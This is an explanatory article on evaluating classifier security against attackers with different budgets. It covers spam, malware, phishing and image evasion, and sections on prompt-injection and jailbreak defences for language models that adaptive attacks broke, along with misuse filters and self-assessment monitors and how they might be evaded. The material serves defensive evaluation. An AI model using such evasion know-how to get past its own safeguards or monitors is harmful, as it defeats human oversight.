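# Measuring the security of machine-learning classifiers against attackers with different budgets and skills

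## Why one percentage cannot describe a classifier's security

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, usually after training on labelled examples. Many classifiers are used for security. A spam filter separates wanted from unwanted email, a spoof detector in a phone's face lock tells a live face from a photograph of one, and a filter on a language model (the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) checks for requests for help with things like biological weapons. Some of the inputs to these classifiers come from people who want them to give the wrong answer. These attackers can range from one person with ten minutes and no training to a salaried team with inside knowledge of the classifier.

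Researchers in adversarial machine learning study attacks on classifiers and try to measure how well a classifier resists them. Product pages often reduce the result to one figure, such as "blocks 90% of attacks". That figure doesn't show who the attackers were, how many tries each one had, or how much harmless traffic the classifier also blocked.

### Thresholds and errors

Most classifiers compute a score for each input, and the operator sets a decision threshold above which an input counts as harmful. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful input that the classifier passes, and a false positive is a harmless input that it blocks. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives. A filter that blocks everything stops every attack, so readers can learn almost nothing from a block rate reported without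 a false-positive rate.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports both kinds of error for a filter on its coding agent, Claude Code. The filter decides which of the agent's actions may go ahead without the user's approval. A fast classifier screens every action, and a slower one re-examines those the first one flags. The fast classifier alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 actions from real traffic and missed 6.6% of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Adding the second classifier lowered the false-positive rate to 0.4% and raised the miss rate to 17%. That may well be a sensible tradeoff, since users who face constant requests for approval stop reading them. But the 17% is based on 52 cases, about nine of which were missed, so from sampling error alone the true rate could be anywhere between roughly 9% and 30%.

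Small false-positive rates matter because the volume of harmless traffic is so large. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters against misuse of language models, mentions an earlier system that refused 0.38% of production traffic. At that rate, a service with a million exchanges a day refuses 3,800 of them. The system also added 23% to computing costs, and both problems limited its use in practice.

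### Attackers and their success rate

Developers normally test a classifier on examples that resemble its training data, and they assume that future inputs will too. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) identifies the failure of this assumption as the core of the security problem, because an attacker deliberately chooses inputs that differ from what the classifier has learned. Ordinary test accuracy therefore gives little guidance about security. The tester first needs a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits. Goals vary between attackers. A virus author wants a false negative, while a dishonest merchant may want a false positive, so that a security system blocks a competitor's customers.

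Once a threat model is set, the usual measure of security is the attack success rate (ASR). The term is used for two different quantities: the share of attack attempts that succeed, and the share of attacked inputs or tasks on which the attacker eventually succeeds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which the two differed widely. Over 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes by attempting prompt injection, planting text in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent acts for the attacker. Participants defeated all 40 challenges, a success rate of 100% by the second measure. The rate per attempt was far lower. On one task, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only 0.4% succeeded when a defence called MELON protected it, which would make MELON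 look excellent if only attempts were counted.

The per-attempt rate also depends heavily on who is trying. On another task in the same competition, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a filter and 23.8% with one. A filter that can only block text should not make attacks easier, so the difference probably comes from a different mix of people and effort. Nasr and colleagues warn that novices, or people resubmitting the same text, may account for most of the entries in an open contest.

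Someone or something must also decide whether an attack succeeded. This is trivial for a spam filter, but for a language model the judge is often another language model. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can go wrong. Many judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless. An attack that fools the filter may also fool the judge, which then records it as a failure. A defence could even run the judge internally and reject whatever the judge would flag, which would guarantee it a perfect score.

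### The quantity a defender wants

Suppose the tester has settled all of this. The defender then wants to know the following quantity, for each class of attackers A and each budget b:

R(A, b) = the highest success rate that any attacker in class A can reach while spending at most b.

The class A fixes the attacker's skill, tools, knowledge of the defence and access to it. The budget b counts one stated unit, such as attempts, hours, dollars or computation. R never falls as b grows, since an attacker can always leave some of the budget unused, and it never falls when A expands to include more capable attackers. A single percentage is at best the value of R for one A and one b. Plotting success against b for a fixed A gives a security evaluation curve, which researchers studying spam and malware filters introduced.

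Access belongs in A because a filter's success rate covers only the traffic that passes through it. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and the classifiers would have blocked nothing an attacker among them sent there, whatever the block rate was for the public.

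Nobody can measure R directly. A tester runs some attacks and records how often the best one works, but an untried attack may work better. Apart from sampling error, every test result is therefore a lower bound on R. Testers of early image classifiers could limit the permitted attacks, for example by allowing each pixel to change by only a small amount. For language models, as Rando and colleagues point out, researchers almost always allow any text, and no search covers every possible text.

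The gap between a test result and R can be large. Nasr and colleagues compared an automated attack with their human participants on the same 29 scenarios. The automated attack broke 69% of them within 800 queries per scenario. The best participant who attempted all 29 broke 75%, and the participants together broke all of them. A team that ran only the automated attack would have reported that nearly a third of the scenarios were secure.

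A year later, an automated attack did better than people in a different setting. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic compared an automated attack system with the bug bounties (cash rewards for outsiders who find a flaw) it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers. Across 8 questions and 3 generations of classifier, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 pairings and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. The bounty results were honest measurements, but they too were lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve. Because such measurements err by underestimating the attacker, Barreno and colleagues follow the custom in computer security of overestimating the attacker when in doubt.

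### Two filters that each stop 90%

Even an accurate attack success rate (ASR) can mislead if it comes from single tries. Suppose a tester sends each of two filters a large set of harmful requests, trying each request once, and each filter stops 90% of them.

In the first filter, chance decides. Every try at every request has an independent 10% probability of getting through. An attacker who makes k tries at one request succeeds at least once with probability

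1 − 0.9^k,

which is 65% for ten tries and 99% for 44. In the second filter, one request in ten always passes and the other nine never do. Repetition gains nothing, and after 44 tries the success rate per request is still 10%.

The single-try test gives the same result for both filters, although they need different remedies. For the first, the defender should limit tries. Closing an account after three blocked requests holds the attacker to a 27% chance of success. Such a limit does little for the second filter, where the defender needs to find the tenth of requests that pass and repair the filter there. An attacker who needs the answer to one particular question gains nothing by trying again against the second filter, but one who would accept any of ten unrelated harmful answers can try each once and has the same 65% chance as against the first. Most real systems fall between these extremes,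 with success rates that vary from request to request, so the tester has to repeat requests to learn which extreme is closer.

### What a clean test leaves open

If none of the n independent attacks in a test succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. By the rule of three, it is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no success in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

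A filter that blocks all 300 attacks in a test could still let through 1% of such attacks. At that rate, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts of the same kind has a 95% chance of at least one success.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent draws from the attacks that matter. Three hundred rewordings of one known trick are closer to one test than to 300. The bound applies only to attacks like those in the sample, so it does not address the lower-bound problem, where the sample is missing a cleverer attack.

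The same arithmetic applies to false positives. Anthropic built a classifier for nuclear-weapons queries and reported, from a preliminary test on synthetic data, a 94.8% detection rate, zero false positives and 96.2% overall accuracy. If every error was a miss, misses made up 3.8% of the whole test and 5.2% of its harmful exchanges, so about 73% of the exchanges were harmful. Only the remaining quarter or so could have produced a false positive. With that mix, a developer would need about 1,100 exchanges in total to bring the upper bound on the false-positive rate down to 1%, and a 1% rate would still mean wrongly flagging many students and engineers.

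### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues showed how far published figures can fall below R by re-testing twelve defences for language models. The group came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and several universities and smaller organisations. Some of the defences target prompt injection and others target jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. Developers had originally reported failure rates near zero for most of the defences. They had usually tested them on a fixed list of known attacks, or with a generic attack program on a small budget. The new tests used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face, and gave them ample computation. These attacks repeatedly revised their text in response to feedback from the defended system.

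For most of the twelve, the ASR rose above 90%, counted as the share of attacked tasks on which the attacker got the wanted result. A model trained to resist injection, MetaSecAlign, went from a reported 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed on 100% of the test requests. Seven of the defences were add-ons that the group could pair with different models on one benchmark of agent tasks. The results for two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, were these:

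| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
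| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini columns are the most instructive because the fixed attack scored 0% there with every defence and also with none. On that model, the fixed test could not have distinguished a good defence from a useless one. On Gemini, PIGuard did best under adaptive attack, but the agent completed 39% of its legitimate tasks with the filter in place, compared with 74% without it.

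Against MELON on a third model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the attack's success rate rose from 76% with no explicit knowledge of how the defence worked to 95% with full knowledge. The two attacks differ in A but have the same query limit.

The study tested whether each defence can be broken and deliberately left the question of how hard that is to later work. It therefore estimates R at a generous budget and provides little information about the rest of the curve. The automated attack could use 800 queries per task, but among the tasks it broke on Gemini, the median number needed was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence, which is a small number for anyone with a script.

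### Is 95% a failing grade?

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", writes about products that promise to catch 95% of these attacks that "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade". Attackers can phrase a malicious instruction in endless ways. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, 59 tries give a 95% chance of at least one success, and sending 59 emails costs nothing. Willison advises users to avoid any agent that can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send information out, however good its filter.

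The replies mostly concern which attackers one has in mind. In *Is 99% Enough?*, a security researcher writing as shavidan123 argues that no language model will ever be fully robust, but that 99% of users could not carry out an optimisation-based attack. The researcher says developers should aim to keep attacks out of those users' reach, and to detect and respond to the rest quickly. In the notation above, a low R for unskilled attackers is worth having even when R for experts is close to 1. Nasr and colleagues concede this for filters, which they call limited but useful because they stop some opportunistic attacks.

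That seems right but incomplete. The 99% is a guess about users in general, and people who set out to do harm are not a random sample of users. One expert can also publish a working attack for everyone else to use, and a system like the one Anthropic tested against its bounties does in two days what took skilled people weeks.

A second reply is that the filter is only one layer among several. A layer that passes suspicious inputs on for closer inspection can have many false positives, as Anthropic explains of its own two-stage classifiers, because a false alarm there uses some extra computation but doesn't show the user a refusal. Several layers can also stop more attacks than one. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks pass both. If the same attacks fool both filters, 10% still pass. An adaptive attacker looks for attacks that fool every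 filter at once, and Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still got through several filters combined.

The disagreement is partly about how much harm a single failure does. For an agent with access to someone's bank account, one successful attack is enough, so Willison's standard fits. For a harmful project that needs many answers over many weeks, a safeguard that adds delay and expense may deter some people even if it can be broken. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues build on this idea in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*. They estimate the effort that evasion takes and use the estimate in a model of how much the AI system adds to the risk. Their calculation needs R as a function of effort, which a single percentage does not provide.

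### A carefully qualified figure

Some figures are published with most of the conditions under which they were measured. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. The model then outputs whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. The test compared Claude Fable 5's self-assessments with the verdicts of a stronger classifier. With false positives held to 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier had marked as possibly harmful, and 94% of those with high priority.

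This is far better than "catches 94% of misuse" because it specifies the model, the standard of comparison and the false-positive rate at which the detection rates hold. But the standard is another classifier, so the 78% measures agreement with that classifier and doesn't account for harmful conversations that both miss.

The 1% false-positive rate also isn't enough to work out what share of flags are correct, because that depends on how rare misuse is. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. Out of a million conversations, the method would flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and about 9,990 harmless ones, so roughly 7% of the flags would be correct. That may be good enough for sorting conversations before human review, but it is far too low for blocking users automatically.

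The missing 22% is not an attack success rate either. Self-assessment runs after the reply, so a flagged conversation may already have given the attacker what he wanted, and the model may have refused in an unflagged one. As with the two imaginary filters, the effect of repetition depends on whether misses are independent, but here repetition can help the defender instead of the attacker. If misses were independent, someone who misused the model in three separate conversations would escape every flag only about 1% of the time. If one style of prompt reliably avoids a flag, he could keep using it indefinitely.

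One reason to worry about the second case is that a prompt that gets the model to help may also bias the model's review of what it just did (O'Shei, 2026, *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*). However, Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that no other method had identified, so it catches some misuse that the older classifiers miss. Neither point establishes how well self-assessment would work against attackers who know about the review and write their prompts to get past it. Estimating R for those attackers would require a test in which they try to evade the review.

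## What it costs to evade a spam or malware filter

By the early 2000s, spammers were getting past filters by padding their messages with harmless words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. These tricks had a cost, since a message full of unrelated text sells less. The first researchers to measure classifier security tried to quantify that cost.

### Filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of adversarial machine learning, call it the field's first work as far as they know. The spammer receives a fixed gain if the spam gets through, but each change to a feature has a cost. A feature is a property that the filter measures, such as whether the word "free" occurs. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes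 that gets the message past the filter, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain.

The filter used naive Bayes, a simple method that scores a message by adding up evidence from each word. A word's contribution is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in spam to its probability in legitimate mail. Because the contributions add up, the spammer faces a version of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the changes that lower the score far enough with the least total effort.

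Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer lost 1 point for each added word and gained 20 for each delivered message, so it was worth adding at most about 20 words. The filter missed 94 spam messages without an attack and all 481 under attack. They then built a second filter that estimates the probability that an incoming message is disguised spam, given the spammer's trade-off. It missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the first filter missed 408 spam messages and the second missed 164.

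This recovery depends on the filter knowing the prices and on the spammer acting as the filter expects. In a version with repeated rounds, the two sides never settled on fixed strategies. Harmless words that the spammer overused in one round stopped working, so he dropped them, and by the following round they worked again. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that neither side would know the other's prices in practice, but they think each could make a rough guess.

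### The cheapest message that gets through

The spammer in that game also knows exactly how the filter works. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) removed this assumption. Its spammer has to learn about the filter by sending test messages, called queries, to a test account and seeing which ones the filter blocks.

They describe the spammer's preferences with an adversarial cost function:

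a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

Here x* is the message the spammer would ideally send, x is the message he actually sends, xᵢ is the value of feature i (1 if a word is present, 0 if not), and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest a(x) among all messages that the filter passes, so it measures how much the spammer must spoil his message to get it through.

Suppose a filter adds up word weights and blocks any message that scores above 2. The spammer's ideal message contains "pills" (weight 3), "discount" (2) and "free" (1), so it scores 6 and he has to lower the score by at least 4 to get through. He sells pills, so removing "pills" hurts him most.

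| Change | Fall in score | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "pills" | 3 | 5 |
| Remove "discount" | 2 | 2 |
| Remove "free" | 1 | 1 |
| Add "thesis" | 1.5 | 1 |
| Add "meeting" | 1 | 1 |

No combination of changes with a total cost of 3 or less lowers the score by more than 3.5, which is not enough to evade the filter. Removing "discount" and adding both harmless words costs 4 and lowers the score by 4.5, so the minimal adversarial cost is 4. If every change cost 1 instead, the minimum would be 2, and the attacker would have to remove "pills" to achieve it.

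Lowd and Meek then asked whether a spammer can find this lowest-cost message without seeing the weights. They call a family of classifiers learnable if some method always finds the message with polynomially many queries. The number of queries then grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which includes the number of features and the length of the classifier's description. If the method only guarantees a message that costs at most k times the minimum, the family is k-learnable.

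They proved two results for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as in the example. If features can take any numerical value, the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as he likes, whatever the prices. He only needs to change the feature with the highest ratio of weight to price. In the example this is "thesis", and if he could add it in any amount, 2.67 units would be enough. If features can only be present or absent, even finding out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict may be computationally infeasible. But if all changes have the same price, the attacker can find a message that costs at most twice the minimum.

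To test this on real mail, they trained two linear filters, a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which sets its weights jointly, on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. They set both to block 10% of legitimate mail. The simulated spammer chose words from a list, and each word added or disguised counted as one change. Each row below covers 1,000 runs, excluding those in which the attack never started.

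| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |

The naive Bayes filter took more than twice as many changes to evade as the maximum entropy filter. Lowd and Meek attribute this to the maximum entropy filter's large weights, which let a spammer achieve more with each change. The comparison probably overstates the gap a little, because the medians leave out runs in which the spammer found no single word that changed the filter's verdict. These made up 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs. They are censored results, since all we know is that evasion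 would take more changes than the attack could reach. Including them would raise both medians, and probably the maximum entropy one more.

The cost function also doesn't count queries. In theory 261,000 test emails count as efficient, but many mail providers would notice them. The spammer needs about a tenth as many queries with the shorter word list, but has to change 34 words instead of 23. Which list is better for him depends on his business, because someone sending a million messages can reuse the words he has found, while someone who needs one particular email delivered has to make all the queries for that email alone.

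### Rare attacks and a choice of when to strike

A minimal adversarial cost describes a single message and doesn't depend on how common attacks are. In *Evaluation of Classifiers*, Cárdenas and Baras (2006) argued that standard tests mislead when attacks are rare. Attacks are usually rare for intrusion detectors, which watch network traffic or system logs for break-ins, so most alarms are false even when the false-positive rate is low, as with the flags from Claude's self-assessment.

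Testers usually draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. On such a curve, a detector that catches every attack with a false-positive rate of 1% looks excellent. Cárdenas and Baras put a different quantity on the horizontal axis, the share of alarms that are false:

B = (1 − p)F / ((1 − p)F + pD)

where p is the share of events that are attacks, F the false-positive rate and D the detection rate. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, B is 99% for that detector. They call the result a B-ROC curve (the B stands for Bayesian). Since the operator rarely knows p, they draw a separate curve for each of several values, from one event in ten to one in ten million.

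An attacker can also choose p by deciding how often to strike. Cárdenas and Baras work through a game with a poor detector that raises an alarm for 75% of attacks and 50% of normal events. An operator who investigates every alarm and nothing else makes the wrong decision in 50% of cases if attacks almost never come. An operator who never investigates is wrong every time there is an attack. But if he picks the policy of never investigating with probability 1/5 and the policy of following the alarm with probability 4/5, his error rate is

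0.2p + 0.8(0.5 − 0.25p) = 0.4

for every p. The attacker's timing no longer matters. Cárdenas and Baras call an evaluation secure in this sense, when no attacker in the permitted class can make the result worse than the stated figure.

The class in this example is very narrow because the attacker can choose how often to attack but can't disguise an attack, so the 75% and 50% stay fixed. Lowd and Meek's spammer, by contrast, changes the filter's input.

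### From a price to a curve

Early tests of this kind each dealt with a particular application and a particular attack. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, turned them into a general procedure. The tester starts by describing the attacker under three headings:

- **Goal:** whether he wants to get harmful inputs through, block legitimate users or extract private information, and whether he has a specific target.
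- **Knowledge:** what he knows of the training data, the features, the learning method and the trained weights, and what feedback he gets from the classifier.
- **Capability:** whether he can tamper with the training data or only with later inputs, how many examples he controls, and which features he can change and by how much.

The tester uses a description of the attacker to work out the attacker's best strategy, applies that strategy to a data set and measures the classifier's performance in the usual way. The tester then raises the limit on what the attacker can do and repeats the test. Plotting performance against the limit gives the security evaluation curve.

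The spam experiment used the first 20,000 emails of TREC 2007, a public collection, half for training and half for testing. Biggio, Fumera and Roli compared two kinds of linear classifier, logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM), each with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words as features. The attacker knew every weight and could add or disguise words in each message, up to a fixed limit. For each limit, the researchers plotted the area under the ROC curve for false-positive rates up to 10%, which can't exceed 0.1.

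With no words changed, all eight filters performed about equally well, so an ordinary test would not have favored any of them. As more words were changed, their performance fell at very different rates. Logistic regression with 20,000 words held up best at every budget. For all eight filters, the performance measure reached zero, meaning every spam message got through, between 30 and 50 changed words.

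Most tests give only a lower bound on R, the best success rate an attacker could reach. But for a linear filter with known weights, the best attack is to change the words with the largest weights first. The curve is therefore exact for this attacker, but only in theory, because the researchers altered lists of features rather than the emails themselves.

In the network-intrusion experiment, the classifier that was more accurate without an attack did worse than the other under attack. The detector learned what normal web traffic looks like from the frequency of each byte value in 20,000 packets, and flagged anything unusual. The researchers tested it on another 20,000 normal packets and 205 malicious ones. The attacker could not alter the test packets but could plant packets in the training data, which makes this a poisoning attack. The planted packets made up from 0 to 50% of the training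 data.

One experiment compared two settings of gamma, a parameter that controls how closely an intrusion detector fits individual training packets. Without an attack, a gamma of 0.5 did slightly better than 0.01, but it did worse once planted packets made up about 1% of the training data (roughly 200 packets). With a gamma of 0.01, performance hardly changed until the planted share passed 30%. At 0.5, the detector learns a small region of "normal" around every training packet, including the planted ones, so real intrusions that resemble them get through. The higher setting is therefore the better choice only if the designer is sure that nobody can plant even 200 packets.

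A curve can still badly understate the danger when the tester doesn't know the best attack. Biggio and Roli recount a 2013 test by Šrndić and Laskov of a detector for malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive attack, which was suited to linear classifiers, succeeded with only 0.025% of the malicious files against a non-linear one. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the non-linearity made the classifier robust, but they later used an attack designed for non-linear classifiers and showed that such detectors were vulnerable too.

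### Budgets for malware and phishing

Counting changed words treats every word as equally hard to change. In malware detection this would be a poor approximation, because the program has to keep working after the attacker alters it. He can easily add code that never runs, but he can't remove the code that does the damage. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) allows for this by letting a feature be harder to change in one direction than in the other. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) gives each feature a cost and a permitted range and gives the attacker a total budget. The limits on pixel changes common in image research are special cases of this scheme.

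*Quantifying the resilience of machine learning classifiers used for cyber security* (Katzir and Elovici, 2018) presents a formal model of the attacker's budget and the cost of manipulating each feature. Katzir and Elovici used it to derive a model robustness score for comparing classifiers, which they tested on dynamic malware detection, where the detector runs a program and monitors its behaviour. Ensembles, which combine the predictions of many models, were more resilient than single models.

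They also proposed two methods for choosing features. One keeps only features that the attacker can't realistically modify, and the other lets the designer trade accuracy for resilience. If the filter in the pills example ignored "thesis" and "meeting", the minimal cost of evading it would rise from 4 to 6, which is the cost of removing "pills" and "free". But the filter would also lose two words that help it recognise legitimate mail.

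Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, measured the effort needed to disguise phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. They used a public set of 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features rated suspicious, neutral or legitimate. They gave an effort score of 1 to changes that a phisher can make within a day, such as improving a feature of the page by one step, and 4 to changes that take weeks, such as building up web traffic. They then used an exhaustive search to find the evasion with the lowest total score for each of 300 phishing sites that all four tested classifiers had caught.

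The classifiers were 92.7% to 96.5% accurate, but all had a median evasion cost of 2. Allagan and colleagues also report the share of sites whose evasion cost exceeds a budget B. Subtracting this share from one gives the attack success rate per attacked site. With a budget of 2, the attacker got 72% to 78% of sites through, depending on the model, and with a budget of 4, about 97%. The three most-edited features accounted for 82% to 96% of the changes. For one of the models, these features were the destinations of the page's links, its security certificate and the destination of its form data.

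They conclude that the prices of the features matter more than the type of classifier. That may be right, but a median that can change only in whole steps would hide modest differences between classifiers. The data set is also old and lacks many signals that current detectors use.

### How much depends on the prices?

None of these studies measured what an attacker actually spends. Dalvi and colleagues chose the values 1 and 20 themselves, Lowd and Meek counted every word as 1, and the phishing figures are estimates of delay, not money.

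If every price is too low by the same factor, every evasion cost is too low by that factor and the ranking of classifiers stays the same. Errors in relative prices are more serious because they can change the ranking. Suppose a spammer can evade one filter by adding ten words and another by registering two new web domains. If a word costs 1 and a domain costs 4, the first filter is more expensive to evade (10 against 8). If a domain costs 6 instead, the second is more expensive (12 against 10).

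Allagan and colleagues varied the costs they had guessed for one of their models. When they doubled the costs of all the easily changed features, the median evasion cost doubled to 4 and the same three features still ranked highest. Random errors of up to 20% in each feature's cost left the median at 2. They also moved the security certificate into a higher-cost group. The median stayed at 2 with all 30 features, because the phisher could switch to other low-cost changes. It rose from 2 to 3 with a reduced set of eight features, where changing the certificate was the main low-cost way to evade the classifier. A wrong cost estimate therefore matters most when a classifier's security depends on one feature. Costs can also change after the test, and certificates are cheap partly because services such as Let's Encrypt give them away.

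A different assumption had a larger effect. When the researchers made it impossible, rather than just expensive, to give features such as domain age and web traffic a fully legitimate value, 17% to 19% of sites in the eight-feature set could no longer evade the three tree-based classifiers at all, though every site could still evade logistic regression. The type of classifier matters a good deal under this assumption, which limits the general conclusion.

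Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018), in *'Security Theater'*, object to a more basic assumption, that an attacker starts from a particular message and gives up if he has to change it too much. Some attackers will send anything that gets through. In simulations on ten data sets, the classifiers were over 90% accurate, but such an attacker evaded them more than 95% of the time on average. But only three of the data sets came from cybersecurity, and an input made to look legitimate may no longer do any harm, as when a spam message loses its sales pitch.

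The time and bandwidth an attack requires do seem to influence attackers, although it is hard to show by how much. In 2006 and 2007 spammers sent huge volumes of messages with the text inside an image, where text filters couldn't read it, but the practice later declined. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) call the exact cause debatable in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*. They say that better filters may have helped, but also that images took more time to generate and more bandwidth to send.

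Measuring how much a file grows when it is altered can reduce the guesswork in estimating the cost of evasion. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) tests programs that automatically alter malware, and counts this growth as part of the cost because the share of files that escape detection isn't enough to judge such a program. Most of the ten leading antivirus products in the test resisted the altered files well, but some of the other products on the scanning service VirusTotal were highly vulnerable. Analysts can measure file size exactly, but they still have to decide how much weight to give it, since an extra megabyte may be almost no burden to a malware author.

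## Image classifier accuracy as the permitted change grows

The prices in spam and malware tests are mostly guesses. Researchers who study image classifiers usually measure how far an altered image is from the original instead, which they can calculate from the pixels. They began this work in the 2010s, after discovering that neural networks, the usual type of image classifier, often misclassify an image after a change too small for a person to notice. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

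### Measuring the size of a change

CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs used in much of this research, has ten classes of object and 10,000 test images. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Each number takes one of 256 levels, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so one step of brightness is 1/255.

If δᵢ is the change to the i-th number, the two most common distances are:

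L∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

L2 = √(Σ δᵢ²)

The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest distance that the threat model permits. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker may change every number in the image by up to 8 steps, or about 3% of the range. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker may change a single number by half its range, or all 3,072 numbers by about 2.3 steps each. Changing every number by 8 steps produces an L2 distance of 1.74, so a budget in one distance has no exact equivalent in the other.

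These budgets roughly represent how much change a person would overlook. If the change is small enough, the image still shows the same thing, so the original label is still correct. The budgets do not represent effort, since a large change to an image takes no more work than a small one.

Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every possible change of size up to ε. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so testers run attacks and count the images still classified correctly, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. Most tests are white-box, meaning that the attacker knows everything about the classifier and can compute the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the image increases the classifier's error fastest. A typical attack takes many small steps along the gradient while keeping the total change within ε.

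### One measurement per image gives the whole curve

Some attacks look for the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. Call this rᵢ for image i, and set it to 0 if the classifier gets the unaltered image wrong. Then

robust accuracy at ε = the share of images with rᵢ > ε.

Sorting the images by rᵢ gives the security evaluation curve for every budget at once. For attacks that need a budget in advance, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) suggests a binary search on each image for the lowest budget at which the attack succeeds.

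This invented example compares two classifiers on ten test images. The smallest changes that cause errors, in steps of 1/255, are 0, 3, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 9 and 10 for classifier A, and 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 9, 11, 12, 14 and 16 for classifier B.

| Budget (L∞) | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% |
| 2/255 | 90% | 60% |
| 4/255 | 80% | 50% |
| 8/255 | 20% | 50% |
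| 12/255 | 0% | 20% |

The curves cross at 6/255, so a tester who reports only the result at 4/255 will recommend A, and one who reports only 8/255 will recommend B. Averages don't show which classifier is better either. The median smallest change that causes an error is 6 steps for both classifiers, but the mean is 5.8 for A and 6.8 for B. B's mean is higher because a few images that are very hard to attack make up for its weakness on the rest.

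### Checks on the attack

A broken attack makes any defence look good. Carlini and colleagues wrote their guide because other researchers had quickly refuted most published defences, and it includes several checks that can reveal a faulty test:

- The success rate should never fall as the budget grows.
- An attack with no limit must succeed on 100% of images, because the attacker could replace the picture with one from another class. If the curve levels off before it gets there, the attack is at fault.
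- At an L∞ budget of 0.5, accuracy can't be better than guessing, because the attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey.
- An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step, and doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate any further. If it does, the attack stopped too early.
- A white-box attack should do at least as well as one that sees only the classifier's outputs. If it does worse, the defence is probably distorting the gradient. That misdirects the attack but leaves the adversarial examples where they were.

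They also recommend combining attacks image by image, so that an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Two attacks that each fool the classifier on half of the images may together fool it on all of them. They warn that a useless defence could still pass every item on their list.

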